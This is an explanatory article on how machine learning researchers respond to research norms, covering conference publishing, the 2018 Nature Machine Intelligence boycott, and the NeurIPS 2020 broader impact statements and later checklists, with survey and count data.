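# How machine learning researchers respond to community norms that constrain research

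## Openness in machine learning and the ways researchers answer a constraint

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from data, such as image recognisers, translation systems and the language models behind chatbots. For most of the field's history, researchers in universities and companies have published nearly everything they found. Since about 2018, parts of the community have tried to limit what colleagues study and release. Conferences have asked authors to write about the harm their work might do, and have sent some papers to reviewers who know ethics or law. The makers of several datasets have withdrawn them. Some laboratories have held back models, as OpenAI did for a time with GPT-2 in 2019. Many researchers have also signed public calls to slow work on the most powerful systems.

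Hardly any of these limits have been legally binding. They are community norms, or shared expectations about how to do research and what to publish. Some are written into conference rules, while others are backed only by colleagues' disapproval. How researchers respond to them depends a good deal on how the field publishes, because that determines what people can refuse one another.

### How the field publishes

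A machine learning paper usually becomes public before anyone has reviewed it. Researchers upload it as a preprint to arXiv, a free online archive that began in physics in 1991. Moderators check that a submission belongs on the site, but not whether its results are right.

At about the same time, the authors submit the paper to a conference. Machine learning relies on conferences to decide which results count, while most sciences rely on journals for this and use conferences for discussion. The three most influential are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers who work on language also publish at the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) and Transactions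 on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) review papers all year round, and some journal papers are also presented at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 of them a place at its December meeting, 64 from TMLR.

Most reviewing runs through OpenReview, a website that handles submissions, reviews and discussion. It is usually double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. The reviewers are mostly unpaid, and many have their own papers under review at the same conference. They bid on the papers they would like to read, as the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines explain, and then score the ones they are assigned. After the authors reply, an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision to a senior area chair. A few program chairs run that year's selection and are responsible for its results. NeurIPS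 requires all reviewers and chairs to declare conflicts of interest, and the system hides a paper from any of them who has shared an institution with one of its authors in the past three years.

Venues differ in how much of the review process they make public. ICLR posts submissions on OpenReview with their reviews and the authors' replies, including for papers it rejects. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors choose whether to publish those of rejected papers. The ACL venues share a review pool, in which authors first collect reviews and then commit the paper to a particular conference.

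According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. The chairs manually checked many papers whose scores and decisions did not match, but did not have time to check them all. Program chairs also cannot read twenty thousand papers for their ethics, so to enforce a norm they must either hand the judgement to volunteers or turn it into a form.

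Authors put up with the process because acceptance is the field's main credential. Hiring committees and doctoral supervisors look for papers at these conferences, and employers publicize the papers their researchers publish there. MCML (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, announced that its researchers had 110 papers at that year's NeurIPS, 94 of them in the main conference. Mila (2026), an institute in Montreal, reported over 90 in the main conference. A rejected author can revise the paper and try the next conference, but that takes months, and another group may publish the same idea in the meantime.

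A conference can therefore attach conditions to what it offers. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, NeurIPS (2026) required people to substantially write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. An author who ignores such a condition may lose credit for a conference publication, but the paper can often still circulate because its preprint is already on arXiv and the conference cannot take it down.

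### What researchers share, and why

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes the field's openness norm as "free sharing of data, algorithms, models, and research papers". Each of these lets a reader do something different. A paper explains a method, the code lets the reader run it, and the data let the reader train a system with it. Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, can run and alter the finished system without paying to train it.

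Openness is a matter of degree. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, describes a scale that runs from the bare idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. The further up the scale a researcher goes, the less skill a stranger needs to repeat or misuse the work. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that researchers can also choose when to release something and to whom. A laboratory might publish a paper at once, withhold the weights for six months, and then give them only to people who apply.

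Ovadya and Whittlestone trace the norm of openness to two broad motives, fairness in who benefits and progress. Openness is fairer because a student at Makerere University in Kampala can read the same papers as a student at MIT. It helps progress because researchers can criticise and build on one another's work only if they can see it. NeurIPS (2026) gave such criticism a place in its programme by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for studies that try to repeat published results, an official track. Without the original code and data, researchers attempting such a study have to guess at details, and if they cannot reproduce the result, it is hard to know whether the error is in the original paper or in their guesses.

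Ovadya and Whittlestone name two risks of restriction itself: a few research groups could gain disproportionate control over how the technology develops, and withholding a result could make it seem more threatening than it is. Sharing is also often in researchers' own interest, because a preprint puts a date on an idea and working code attracts users and citations.

Hagendorff takes the other side, arguing that open tools lead to "deskilling", in which ready-made software steadily lowers the expertise that misuse requires. He thinks the field should work out which results to withhold. People object to such proposals for different reasons. Some hold openness as a basic value of science and oppose any reduction in it. Others accept that a result could do harm but think withholding it is futile, because somebody else will soon produce it. Evidence that a delay had provided useful time might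 persuade people who think restriction is futile, but it would give those who object on principle much less reason to change their minds. Surveys have since measured how widespread the attachment to sharing is, and several of the largest AI companies have stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models.

### The boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*

Researchers have also acted together to defend openness. In 2001 the editorial board of the *Machine Learning* journal resigned together and set up JMLR, which charges neither readers nor authors. By 2018 nearly all the field's major outlets did the same. The Nature Publishing Group then announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge readers a subscription from January 2019.

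Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote a statement against the new *Nature* journal about machine learning. The signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal and, as Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported, not to review or edit for it. They saw "no role for closed access or author-fee publication" in the field's future, so they rejected journals that charge authors as well as those that charge readers. Dietterich said his aim was "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with few resources, in a remark that Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (2018) quotes from the magazine *Science*.

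Signatures accumulated quickly. The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) reported more than 2,000 on 30 April, from people in industry as well as universities. Nine days later, Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported more than 2,500. Hutson's *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion* (2018) put the total at about 3,000 by 15 May, mostly from academic computer scientists.

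Part of the worry was about careers. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, told Times Higher Education that Nature plays an outsized role in career decisions in other fields. If hiring committees in machine learning began to reward publication under the Nature name, researchers would have a reason to publish behind a paywall even if they opposed paywalls. A collective pledge is a sensible answer because researchers who refuse don't lose ground if their peers refuse too. The publisher, Springer Nature, replied that selective journals are expensive to run and that it is fairer to spread the cost over many readers than to charge it to a few authors.

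The journal opened on schedule. It later let authors pay a fee to make their papers free to read, which the statement had also rejected. Its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, reached 25.9 for 2021, the highest of 144 journals in its category. So the journal still got good papers despite the boycott, although we can't tell from an impact factor whether any came from people who had signed. The big conferences remained the most important venues, and their papers are still free to read. It is hard to say whether the statement contributed to that, because one new journal might never have displaced them.

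The episode is good evidence that machine learning researchers can organise quickly when they think somebody is closing off their field. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a limit on dangerous results, because the quarrel was over payment. The two sides held similar views on disclosure, and the journal encourages preprints and asks authors to make their code and data available. A person could sign Dietterich's statement and still think it right to keep a harmful model private. Most people also gave up little by signing, because they had never published in the journal and had plenty of other places to publish.

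### Five responses to a constraint

Suppose a conference adopts a new rule that any paper using recordings of people's voices must show that the speakers agreed. Researchers could respond in five ways. The examples here are invented.

- *Substantive compliance* means changing what one studies, how one does it or what one releases because of the norm. A research group deletes the recordings it had collected from the web and starts again with forty volunteers who have signed consent forms.
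- *Minimal compliance* means meeting the letter of the rule with as little effort as possible. An author adds a link to the terms of use of the website where the recordings came from, and changes nothing else.
- *Gaming* means appearing to comply in order to gain a benefit, without doing what the rule requires. An author who never contacted a single speaker ticks the box for "consent obtained" so that the paper will go out to reviewers.
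- *Resistance* means openly disputing, refusing or campaigning against the rule. Sixty professors publish a letter saying that the rule would end research on historical radio archives, and call on the program chairs to drop it.
- *Exit* means moving the work to a venue, platform or employer where the rule does not apply. A doctoral student sends the same paper, unaltered, to a conference that has no policy on voices.

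The categories overlap in practice. Dietterich's statement was resistance, while the editors who left to found JMLR combined resistance with exit. Minimal compliance and gaming can produce the same short paragraph in a paper, and a reader may need to know what the author did in the laboratory to tell them apart. The categories are also not ranked morally, since a researcher who resists a badly designed rule may take its purpose more seriously than one who complies with a two-line statement.

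### What counts as evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show which response researchers chose. The easiest to collect is a count, made by a program, of how many papers in a set of thousands contain a section on social effects and how long those sections are. This measures what researchers write but gives little evidence of how they do research. Comparing versions of a paper gives better evidence. If the preprint from before review describes one dataset and the final paper another, something in the work has changed, though an ordinary technical complaint from a reviewer could also be the cause. Violations that organisers catch are direct evidence of conduct, but their number is only a lower bound and depends on how hard anyone looked. Surveys can provide evidence of researchers' reasons, but the results depend on who chooses to answer, and respondents don't have to act on what they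 say.

Signing a petition is public, so it carries slightly more risk than answering a survey. The best count of how often signatories do what they pledged comes from outside machine learning. In 2012 academics began signing the Cost of Knowledge, a petition against the publisher Elsevier that eventually gathered nearly 16,000 names. Over 80% of the signatories pledged not to publish in Elsevier's journals. Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether signatories in chemistry and psychology had kept that pledge, with about 500 people in each field. They could not identify 21% of the people and found no later publications for another 19%. Of the whole sample, 23% had since published with Elsevier and 37% had published only elsewhere. Among those who published at all, 38% had broken the pledge within about four years.

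Heyman and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figure. Many of the pledge-breakers were middle authors who perhaps had little say over the choice of journal, and some may not have known that Elsevier owned the title. The count also misses some breaches, because it leaves out papers that Elsevier journals rejected or were still considering. The study covered only what signatories published after signing, so it cannot show how many of those who kept the pledge would have avoided Elsevier anyway. Even so, the result fits the incentives that Heyman and colleagues describe. A signatory gains most by continuing to publish in Elsevier's better journals while everyone else boycotts the publisher. A pledge to slow down research would create much the same incentives.

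A completed form can be even weaker evidence. If organisers reject every paper that arrives without one, nearly every paper will have one, and the form will look much the same whether its author spent a week on the question or two minutes. A change to the research itself is more informative because it requires extra work or a sacrifice. Researchers who throw out a dataset have to run their experiments again, and those who keep weights private give up users and citations. People seldom make such changes for show, although some make them only because a reviewer insisted.

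Changed work is also the hardest response to observe. A student who drops a project after thinking about its misuse leaves no paper to count, and an author who moves to another conference rarely says why. Studies of published papers tend to miss both people but capture every perfunctory paragraph, so they probably make researchers look somewhat more grudging than they are.

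## The broader impact statement at NeurIPS 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS became one of the first large AI conferences to require a broader impact statement in every paper, a section on the possible good and bad effects of the work on society. The rule applied to everyone who submitted, including theorists and companies building products, and NeurIPS published the statements with the accepted papers. The organisers dropped the rule after one year. Researchers have since counted and read the statements, so we know a fair amount about what authors wrote, but much less about whether the rule changed how anyone did research.

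### The proposal of 2018

Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) argued for such a rule in *It's Time to Do Something*, an essay they first posted online in March 2018. They wrote it for the Future of Computing Academy, a young group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They complained that computer scientists praise the benefits of their inventions in papers and grant applications but leave out the harms, as if doctors wrote about what a treatment cures and never about its side effects. The harms they listed included lost jobs, weaker privacy and fake video that might threaten democracy.

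Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist that a paper "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Most authors already advertised the benefits of their work, so in practice reviewers would be asking for the harms. Authors would have to support what they wrote with earlier research or reputable journalism. Hecht and colleagues admitted that "reasonable" was vague and suggested starting with a generous rule that a paper should address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage.

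The proposal would have penalised researchers more for failing to disclose harm than for causing it. Hecht and colleagues thought reviewers should reject, for misrepresenting its effects, a hypothetical paper that predicts illness from people's social media posts and never mentions privacy or discrimination. Researchers who admitted that their work would do more harm than good could still publish it, although Hecht and colleagues thought employers and promotion committees should hold it against those who kept choosing such projects.

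They answered the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology by arguing that authors already make such predictions whenever they claim a benefit. They expected some authors to paste in boilerplate and discouraged it, but thought that even boilerplate would improve on a literature that hardly ever mentioned harm. NeurIPS easily met that low standard. Their essay also set a much higher one, the hope that researchers who had to describe a technology's harms would start to build different technologies.

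### What NeurIPS asked for

NeurIPS published its call for papers in February 2020. Ofer (2020) quoted the new wording in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. The organisers told authors to cover the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work and to discuss both good and bad outcomes. They also reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, for example if its main purpose was to injure people.

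The detailed instructions were milder. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) allowed anyone whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a foreseeable application, to write that the section was not applicable, and suggested the wording "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". It gave other authors a fill-in-the-blank outline covering a positive impact, a negative consequence and what might happen if the system failed. The section did not count towards the eight-page limit. Reviewers would check whether it was adequate, but NeurIPS promised not to reject any paper solely because of it.

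NeurIPS referred authors to the 2018 essay by Hecht and colleagues for motivation and guidance but did not adopt its enforcement mechanism. Hecht and colleagues had wanted reviewers to reject papers that did not mention obvious harms, whereas NeurIPS did not penalize authors for leaving them out.

An author who disclosed a possible misuse might even be worse off for it. In a December 2020 blog post, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, worked through the official instructions. She pointed out that reviewers could not reject a paper over its statement, but they could flag the research itself for the ethics review that NeurIPS began that year. If an author knew of a misuse that reviewers were unlikely to think of, describing it might prompt a flag, and leaving it out could not make the outcome any worse. Hullman concluded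 that it would be slightly safer to say nothing.

The organisers were also still deciding what they wanted from the statements. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told reporters in February that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to avoid revealing authors' identities to reviewers. The organisers later asked for them in the version that reviewers saw. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), Littman said that norms for the statements were "not yet well established" and that he expected them to take shape over the next several conferences.

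Researchers began arguing about the rule within days. Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues" and thought that specialists in ethics or social impact should do this work. He suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish their own impact statements. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, disagreed. She told VentureBeat that researchers need to think about the uses of machine learning research themselves because industry picks it up so quickly, and that leaving the question to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher".

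Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects in video, told Grosse that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he feared what it could do to the world. He gave up a successful line of work before anyone had written an impact statement for NeurIPS, and no such statement would have required him to stop.

One reader of Ofer's post on the forum LessWrong predicted "extra fluff sections" in which authors pretended to care, but thought this would still be a small gain if it made concern about safety more normal. Another cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it.

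### How much authors wrote

Hullman quotes figures that the program chairs published after the conference. About 9% of submissions had no impact section, and most of the others had one of about a hundred words. NeurIPS received over 9,400 full papers that year, so roughly 850 lacked the section, which the call had made mandatory. Some authors may have refused, and others may have forgotten or believed the early report that only final versions needed one. The chairs rejected none of these papers for the omission, but they required the section in the final version of every accepted paper, and authors added it once publication depended on it.

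Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) made the fullest count in *AI Ethics Statements*. They extracted the impact sections of all 1,898 accepted papers and matched them with the subject areas authors had chosen at submission. Among other things, they wanted to know how many authors had in effect declined to write an impact statement.

To count opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt, then read and labelled the remaining 361 by hand. Of these, 74 were ambiguous. Some authors wrote that the section did not apply to them but then mentioned a practical application, and one wrote that a method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10% of papers. The ambiguous statements do not affect the result much, since the share would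 be about 7% if all of them counted as attempts and about 11% if none did.

Opting out depended strongly on the subject, as did length.

| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

The instructions allowed theorists to opt out, so we shouldn't read the 25% opt-out rate as a sign of resistance. It is more surprising that three quarters of theorists wrote something when a ready-made sentence would have satisfied the organisers. They may have taken the question seriously, or they may have thought a paragraph looked better than a refusal, but we can't tell which from the length of their statements.

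Differences between employers and regions were small. Authors at universities opted out of 11% of papers and authors at companies opted out of 7%, though the company figure is based on only eight statements. Papers whose authors all worked in the United States had longer statements than papers whose authors all worked in China (182 words compared with 135). Ashurst and colleagues say this could reflect different attitudes to ethics or, more simply, the requirement that NeurIPS papers be in English.

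Across all papers, the statements had a mean length of 169 words, or about seven sentences, and a median of 138 words. The example that NeurIPS pointed authors to was 191 words long, so many may have matched its length. Opt-outs explain little of the brevity. Excluding them raises the mean only to 184 words, and another 176 statements were 60 words or shorter but still counted as attempts.

The shortest statements read only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words and 150 sentences, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model and a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed deliberate misuse, fairness and the energy such models consume. The paper won one of that year's best paper awards. It had 31 authors, some of whom contributed mainly to this analysis. A separate section credited the people who had worked on fairness, threats and ethical impacts.

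Both statements satisfied the rule. A two-word statement may have been accurate for a proof about an algorithm's speed, and nobody should expect a doctoral student and a supervisor to match a team with its own policy researchers. The GPT-3 statement shows what authors could do with unlimited space when they treated social effects as a research question. The requirement gave that kind of work a recognised place in a NeurIPS paper, but OpenAI probably would have done much of it anyway, because it had already made misuse a public issue with GPT-2 the year before.

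The GPT-3 paper also skews some of the comparisons between fields. Impact statements in papers on natural language processing, which deals with text and speech, averaged 340 words, or 223 without the GPT-3 paper. The lower figure is still about a third longer than the average for computer vision papers, which was 166 words. Computer vision includes facial recognition, which Redmon thought would hardly get published if people took its effects seriously.

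### What authors wrote about

Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors wrote more about benefits than harms. They counted how often synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, appeared in the statements, excluding negated uses. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 for synonyms of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" appeared an average of 1.3 times and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. Ninety per cent of statements contained a positive term, 80% a negative one and only 37% a term for limitation.

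They rightly call this a crude proxy. The count misses benefits described without any word for "positive", such as a method's potential to help hospitals detect cancer. It can also mislead in the other direction, because the outline that NeurIPS offered authors contained the words "negative consequences". An author could fill in the outline and be counted as discussing the negative side without describing any particular harm. The gap between 4.6 and 3.6 is therefore weak evidence on its own, and finding out whether authors avoided discussing harms required reading the statements.

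Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements, about one in six, and sorted their contents into themes. Some themes concern how authors described consequences: whether as good or bad, how specifically, and with how much certainty. Others concern the areas of life or research that authors thought their work would affect, and the remedies they recommended. On harms, the findings are consistent with the word counts. Some authors discussed only benefits, others declared that their work had no negative impact, and others mentioned a negative impact only briefly.

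Many statements were also vague. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman (2024) looked back on this research and described many of the statements as "fairly vacuous". An author might name privacy or fairness without saying whose privacy was at risk or how, and without citing existing research on the subject. Hecht and colleagues had asked for such citations in 2018.

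The statements most often mentioned harms that machine learning researchers already studied. Of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, 24% mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand why a model gives a particular answer) each appeared in 10%, and labour in 6%. Job loss had been one of the most prominent examples in the 2018 essay, which devoted a whole case to automated home care. Bias and robustness have their own machine learning literatures, with datasets and numerical scores, so an author can present them as problems that further machine learning will solve. Unemployment is not that kind of problem, and it may also have seemed too remote from any single paper.

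Where authors were based probably also affected which harms the statements mentioned, because authors are more likely to think of harms that people around them discuss. Two thirds of the papers had at least one author in North America, and only three of the 1,898 had one in Africa.

The remedies in the statements concerned what someone should do in future. An author might recommend testing a system for bias before using it, which could be good advice but does not show that the author had changed anything in the research. By the time people write the last section of a conference paper, they have usually chosen the data, run the experiments and got the result they want to publish.

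### How authors went about it

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of the Montreal company Element AI surveyed researchers about their experience writing the statements in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). They shared an anonymous questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media and received 50 responses. About 37 of the respondents had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year, a small fraction of its many thousands of authors. Respondents chose to take part, so people with strong feelings about the rule are probably overrepresented.

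Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. About five in six wrote it with their co-authors and asked nobody else. Almost half found it easy. An hour is enough to write 138 words, but it leaves little time to read what sociologists or lawyers have written about a technology, which an engineer is least likely to know.

More than 75% of respondents believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Authors couldn't see the review process, but their beliefs fit the chairs' report that about 850 missing statements had led to no rejections. Researchers who think nobody will read a section have a reason to finish it quickly, and this seems to explain the short statements better than a general indifference to society.

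Of the 50 respondents, 28 (56%) did not think "broader impact" was the right way to frame the question, and 22 (44%) did. These figures don't measure support for the requirement, because someone could want authors to discuss harm and still find the phrase too broad. Theorists were as divided as everyone else, and so were people in universities and in companies. Early-career and mid-career researchers liked the framing more than students and senior researchers did.

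The written comments were mixed. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." A third saw the statement as another burden on people who already worked too much, and some said they were not qualified to judge the social effects of their research. Others appreciated the exercise, and one wrote that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The survey was too small to establish how common either attitude was among all the authors.

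The respondent who objected to writing fiction was resisting the rule, at least anonymously, but may well have submitted a paragraph that looks like everyone else's. The survey mostly describes minimal compliance. Gaming is harder to find, because authors gained nothing by pretending to have thought deeply.

### The risks that Prunkl and colleagues listed

Before NeurIPS introduced its requirement, funders had asked scientists to describe the social impact of their projects, and hospitals and universities had boards that approve research on people. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) used this experience to identify six risks for NeurIPS: poor statements, the trivialisation of ethics, negative attitudes among researchers, a false sense of security, unintended messages about who is responsible, and a more polarised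 community.

Earlier requirements of this kind gave good reason to expect poor statements. The US National Science Foundation had long asked grant applicants about broader impacts, and by 2007 critics were complaining about a lack of substance. In a British experiment that Prunkl and colleagues describe, nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few wrote about the environment, and none wrote about later effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt unqualified for the task. The NeurIPS statements look much the same. They are short, emphasise benefits over harms, and are strongest on problems that the authors knew from their own work.

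It is harder to decide whether the rule trivialised ethics, as Grosse had feared. Ashurst and colleagues think the large number of very short statements could be read as a sign that it did. But many of these came from theorists who had little to report, and a padded discussion of how a mathematical bound might affect democracy would arguably have trivialised the subject more. Vague statements from researchers whose work did have foreseeable uses are stronger evidence that the rule trivialised ethics.

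Negative attitudes appeared in the survey and on social media. Nobody had measured attitudes beforehand, so the rule may have created hostility or only prompted people to express hostility they already felt. Opinions in the survey did not divide between industry and universities, which is some evidence against polarisation, but 50 people are too few to settle the question. No one seems to have tested whether the statements gave readers a false sense of security. That would take an experiment in which some people read a paper with its statement and others read it without.

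Prunkl and colleagues feared, among other things, that researchers would come to see ethics as something to tick off after the real work. The design of the rule did give that impression, because NeurIPS put the statement after the main text and outside the page limit. This spared authors from giving up space for results, but it also let them write the section last and let reviewers skip it.

Prunkl and colleagues also hoped the statements would help researchers anticipate harms earlier, act on them, reflect more on their work, and show others where the field agreed. Ashurst and colleagues found signs in the statements of reflection and of agreement about which problems matter, but reported no evidence of action. This is partly because dropped projects leave no trace in published papers. The timing also made action unlikely, because NeurIPS asked for the statement after the project was over,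 whereas an ethics board reviews a project before it starts.

### The end of the requirement, and whether it had a fair trial

In March 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced that the next year's program chairs were replacing the separate section with a form about research practice, which included one question on negative social impact. Authors could now discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The chairs praised the 2020 statements as part of "a huge step forward". They said they made the change because authors, in a survey and elsewhere, had asked for more guidance and flexibility, and because they wanted to place "minimal burden" on authors. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that hostility to the requirement played some part,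 which is plausible, although the announcement doesn't mention it.

Supporters can reasonably answer that the requirement never had a proper trial. It lasted for one conference, and Littman had expected the norms to need several. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year is too short to judge it, especially when authors had little warning, little guidance and almost no incentive to do more than the minimum. Authors also disagreed about what the question meant. Some wrote about effects on society, some about effects on their own technical field, some about reproducibility, and some only about consequences in the next few months. In the Element AI survey, 92% wanted examples to follow, and in a second year authors would have had 1,898 from the first.

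This is convincing about confusion but less so about lack of effort. Someone who writes about reproducibility when the organisers wanted social harm has misunderstood the task, and a page of good examples would probably help. But guidance did exist, in the 2018 essay, a later post by Hecht and a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and NeurIPS linked to all three. Many of the people who spent an hour on their statements had not found the task difficult. More examples could also encourage copying, and one survey respondent expected authors to turn to previous years' papers for "inspiration". Prunkl and colleagues acknowledge that authors can get lost if guidance is too loose and write boilerplate if it is too detailed.

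Incentives would probably have made more difference, but they are difficult to design. If reviewers had scored the statements, authors would have taken more care over them, but would also have had more reason to hide a harm that might get their paper rejected, unless reviewers reliably rewarded candour. The reviewers were mostly machine learning researchers with no more training in social questions than the authors. The British nanoscientists wrote about laboratory safety even though they had money at stake. Those among them who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which suggests that help may matter as much as pressure. Prunkl and colleagues proposed prizes for good statements and a pool of ethics experts whom authors could consult. Either would have been a fairer test of what researchers can do, though both require money or volunteers' time.

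Hullman later suggested an easier change. Authors would discuss social effects in the related work section and cite people who had studied them. Researchers already know how to do this, and they know that reviewers punish missing citations. A reader replied that authors would cite any critical paper they could find before the deadline, and that everyone would soon be citing the same few. The objection has some merit, since requiring citations gives people a reason to cite work they haven't read.

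The same reader asked for evidence that any impact statement had done more than pad a paper, and proposed a trial. NeurIPS could exempt a random half of its papers from the statement and check a year later whether the other half had turned out more ethical. It would be hard to agree on a measure of "more ethical", and a year is probably too short. But the trial would provide a comparison group, which NeurIPS lacked because the 2020 rule applied to every author and the 2021 chairs then changed it for everyone at once.

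## Checklists and optional impact statements since 2021

The checklist that replaced the NeurIPS impact statement in 2021 soon became a model for the ACL venues, while ICML later chose a short mandatory statement. All three let authors with little to report finish quickly. Researchers who counted responses at NeurIPS and the ACL venues found a wide gap between how authors handled questions about social harm and how they handled questions about technical detail.

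### The NeurIPS checklist

Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs who designed the checklist, made most of it about disclosure. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about what their paper contains. The question on social harm in NeurIPS's 2021 *Checklist* was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" A team could truthfully answer yes if it described serious misuse it foresaw and released its system anyway, but would have to answer no if it had dropped the most dangerous part of its project without mentioning it in the paper.

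The chairs required everyone to complete the form, but wrote that answering "no" was fine in some cases and would not lead to rejection. They made explanations optional. They also tried to fix two faults of the 2020 statement. To reach authors earlier, they put the questions into the LaTeX template that people use to write their papers. To make disclosure safer, they promised to tell reviewers to reward authors who were open about limitations and harms, though authors still had to trust anonymous reviewers to do so.

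NeurIPS still uses the checklist but has reworded it. Jessica Hullman quotes the 2023 version, which limited the question on negative impacts to cases where it was "appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to assess whether research is reproducible, includes a later version in which authors address positive and negative effects together. Under its checklist guidelines, NeurIPS desk-rejects any paper submitted without the checklist, so researchers have had to look at what the papers contain to learn how authors responded.

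### Impact statements once they were optional

For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2021 for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact". They found a discussion of social effects in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, when NeurIPS required a statement, about 90% of accepted papers included some attempt at one.

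The search may have missed discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers that their program had passed over and found no missed discussions. A sample that small could easily contain none even if the program had missed one discussion in ten, and it can't rule out one in five. Even at one in five, though, fewer than half of the papers would have had a statement. Most authors stopped writing statements once they were optional and took space from the results. Among those who continued, the median statement in the main text was 113 words long, a little shorter than in 2020.

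Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the statements to see who authors thought should deal with the harm, and found that they often named someone else. In 33 statements (14%), authors attributed possible harm to malicious users, such as people who make deepfakes, and in 41 (18%) they warned against using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong setting. Some told practitioners to take care but gave little advice on how. Others argued that their paper posed no harms beyond those of its whole subfield, or recommended that future research look into the matter. More than a third of the statements (84) discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms.

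Some of this delegation is reasonable. Someone who improves a general method for grouping similar data can't know whether a hospital or an advertiser will use it, and the hospital is better placed to check its own results. The argument about the subfield is weaker, because everyone in the subfield can make it, and then nobody has to act. Liu and colleagues also worry that authors who write about how little control they have may come to believe it more strongly. This remains a guess, because they didn't measure what authors believed before or after writing.

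Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five (2.2%) described one that the authors had carried out. In one of the five, the authors acknowledged that training large models harms the environment and offered an algorithm that needs far less computation. This could be substantive compliance, but machine learning researchers have always wanted faster algorithms, and the team may well have developed this one for its speed and then noticed that it also saved energy.

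### Optional and compulsory statements in music and language research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines two conferences in neighbouring fields with different rules on ethics statements. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offers authors an optional extra page for ethics, so a statement takes no space from the rest of the paper. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement.

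| Conference | Rule | Papers with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required, with an opt-out for theory | About 90% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Optional, inside the page limit | 33% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional, on an extra page | 28% (37 of 133) |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers only | Required | 98% (49 of 50) |

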